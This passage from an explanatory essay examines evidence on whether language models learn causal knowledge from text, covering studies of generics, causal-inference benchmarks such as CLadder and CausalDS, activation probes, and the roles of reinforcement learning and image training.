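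A more recent study, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the change of method matters. It tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on similar statements. The models' direct answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 to 0.84. The property's predictability for each model, given the subject, correlated with the same ratings at only 0.39 to 0.46. The same model can therefore appear to match people more closely when researchers use its direct answers, which may explain part of GPT-4's advantage.

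The same study gives better evidence that images are unnecessary. Its hardest test compared statements like "ducks lay eggs" with statements like "cars have radios". People think the first kind of property is slightly less common than the second (69% against 74%), so a model that tracked only how common properties are would rate the first kind as less characteristic. Seven of the twelve models tested rated the first kind as more characteristic, even after Abassy and colleagues controlled for how common each model thought the properties were. Three of those seven are language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that process only text, although their developers had tuned them to follow instructions. The test used only twelve statements of each kind.

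A model could learn this distinction without learning causes. Dictionaries define planes by their wings and not by their passengers, so a model might learn the difference from definitions and still not know what would happen to a plane that lost a wing.

### Questions that supply the data

The best-known tests of causal inference give the language model all the information it needs. Each of the about 10,000 questions in CLadder (2023) states the causal graph and the relevant numbers, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Such a question might give the pressure model of the barometer with its figures, then ask for the chance of a storm if someone forces the needle low. The right answer is 16%, and a language model that confused forcing the needle low with seeing it fall would answer 50%.

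In the original tests, GPT-4 answered 62.0% of CLadder's questions correctly. With a prompt that guided it through the causal steps, it scored 83.4% on questions about association but 67.5% on questions about interventions, according to figures reproduced in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). Another early benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests whether models can identify which causal relations follow from a list of correlations. Models did poorly at first, though training on similar questions helped.

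Those scores are now out of date. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), most of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on CLadder are above 90%, and the lowest is about 70%. The study also found three ways in which the program that generates CLadder's questions makes answers predictable without causal reasoning. For instance, if every question about a certain story had the same answer, a model could learn that answer without doing the calculation. On *CausalDS* (2026), a newer benchmark for data analysis, ten of twelve recent models scored 100% on the tasks about prediction and association, but those tasks do not require a model to work out what an intervention would do.

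High scores on CLadder are reasonable evidence that models can do causal calculations when given the causal graph, but the scores don't show whether a model knows which graph correctly describes barometers.

Real studies rarely come with a causal graph, and a reader has to judge what each finding is evidence for. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, test whether language models can make this judgment. In one example, researchers study whether smart meters reduce electricity use by sending letters that encourage randomly chosen households to install one. The method works only if the letters affect electricity use solely through the meters. But the letters also contain tips on saving energy, and they reduce use even in homes that can't have a meter. This finding counts against that assumption, but it is irrelevant to another possible problem, that the letters prompt landlords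 to renovate.

Kong and Li wrote 49 pairs of prompts like this, with the same finding but different questions, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. A model that reacted only to how bad the finding sounded would fail every pair. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained a probe on each model's activations using 144 other prompts. The probes got 18 to 21 pairs right. Qwen2.5's own highest-scoring answers were right for only four pairs.

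The gap between 21 and four suggests that Qwen2.5 represents more about the evidence than it uses when it answers. Some of the gap comes from the probe's training, because a classifier trained on the model's scores for the four possible answers got eight pairs right. But the probe still got 21 right when Kong and Li left out all the training prompts about the type of study they were testing, so it hadn't just memorised each type. They acknowledge that they showed only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

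### What training beyond text adds

Developers no longer train their leading systems on text alone, so a correct answer about causes may result partly from other kinds of training. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish the initial training, which fits a model to the distribution of text, from later training, in which developers use examples of helpful responses and often reward the answers that people prefer. After the later training, the model's probabilities reflect what makes a good response as well as what people tend to write.

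Reinforcement learning can also supply interventions. When a model changes one line of a program, runs it and gets an error, it has carried out a small experiment. Many such attempts during training can teach it facts about software that appear nowhere in its corpus. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with this kind of active training to find causes more reliably than models that learn only from a fixed body of text.

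The cleanest way to measure the effect would be to give the same causal questions to a text-only model and to later versions of it, but none of the experiments described here does this. The two that come closest used models trained only on text. Chinchilla could interpret a new experiment whose results were in its prompt, but Llama 2 could not combine facts from its training text to find the causes they implied. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. Reasoning about a text in the prompt seems to be easier for models than connecting facts from separate documents.

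Training on images has not made models as reliable with pictures as they are with text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

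This makes it less likely that images explain most of what models know about causes, but the evidence is indirect. A model may misread a picture in a test and still have learned a lot from billions of pictures in training. The exam is also a poor guide to causal reasoning, because only eight of its questions are about causes or hypothetical situations. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 73% also depends on which kinds of question they chose.

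The subject of a question can help show where a model's knowledge came from. A system that predicts which change will fix a bug may have learned this by fixing thousands of bugs in training. It is unlikely to have handled a barometer, and photographs of barometers rarely show what happens when someone seals one in a box. If it correctly predicts that the sealed barometer won't fall before a storm, it probably learned the relevant facts about air pressure from text. It may still have learned to combine those facts through reinforcement learning. Its answer is therefore good evidence that text contains the necessary information, but weaker evidence that a model can learn to use that information just by learning to predict text.
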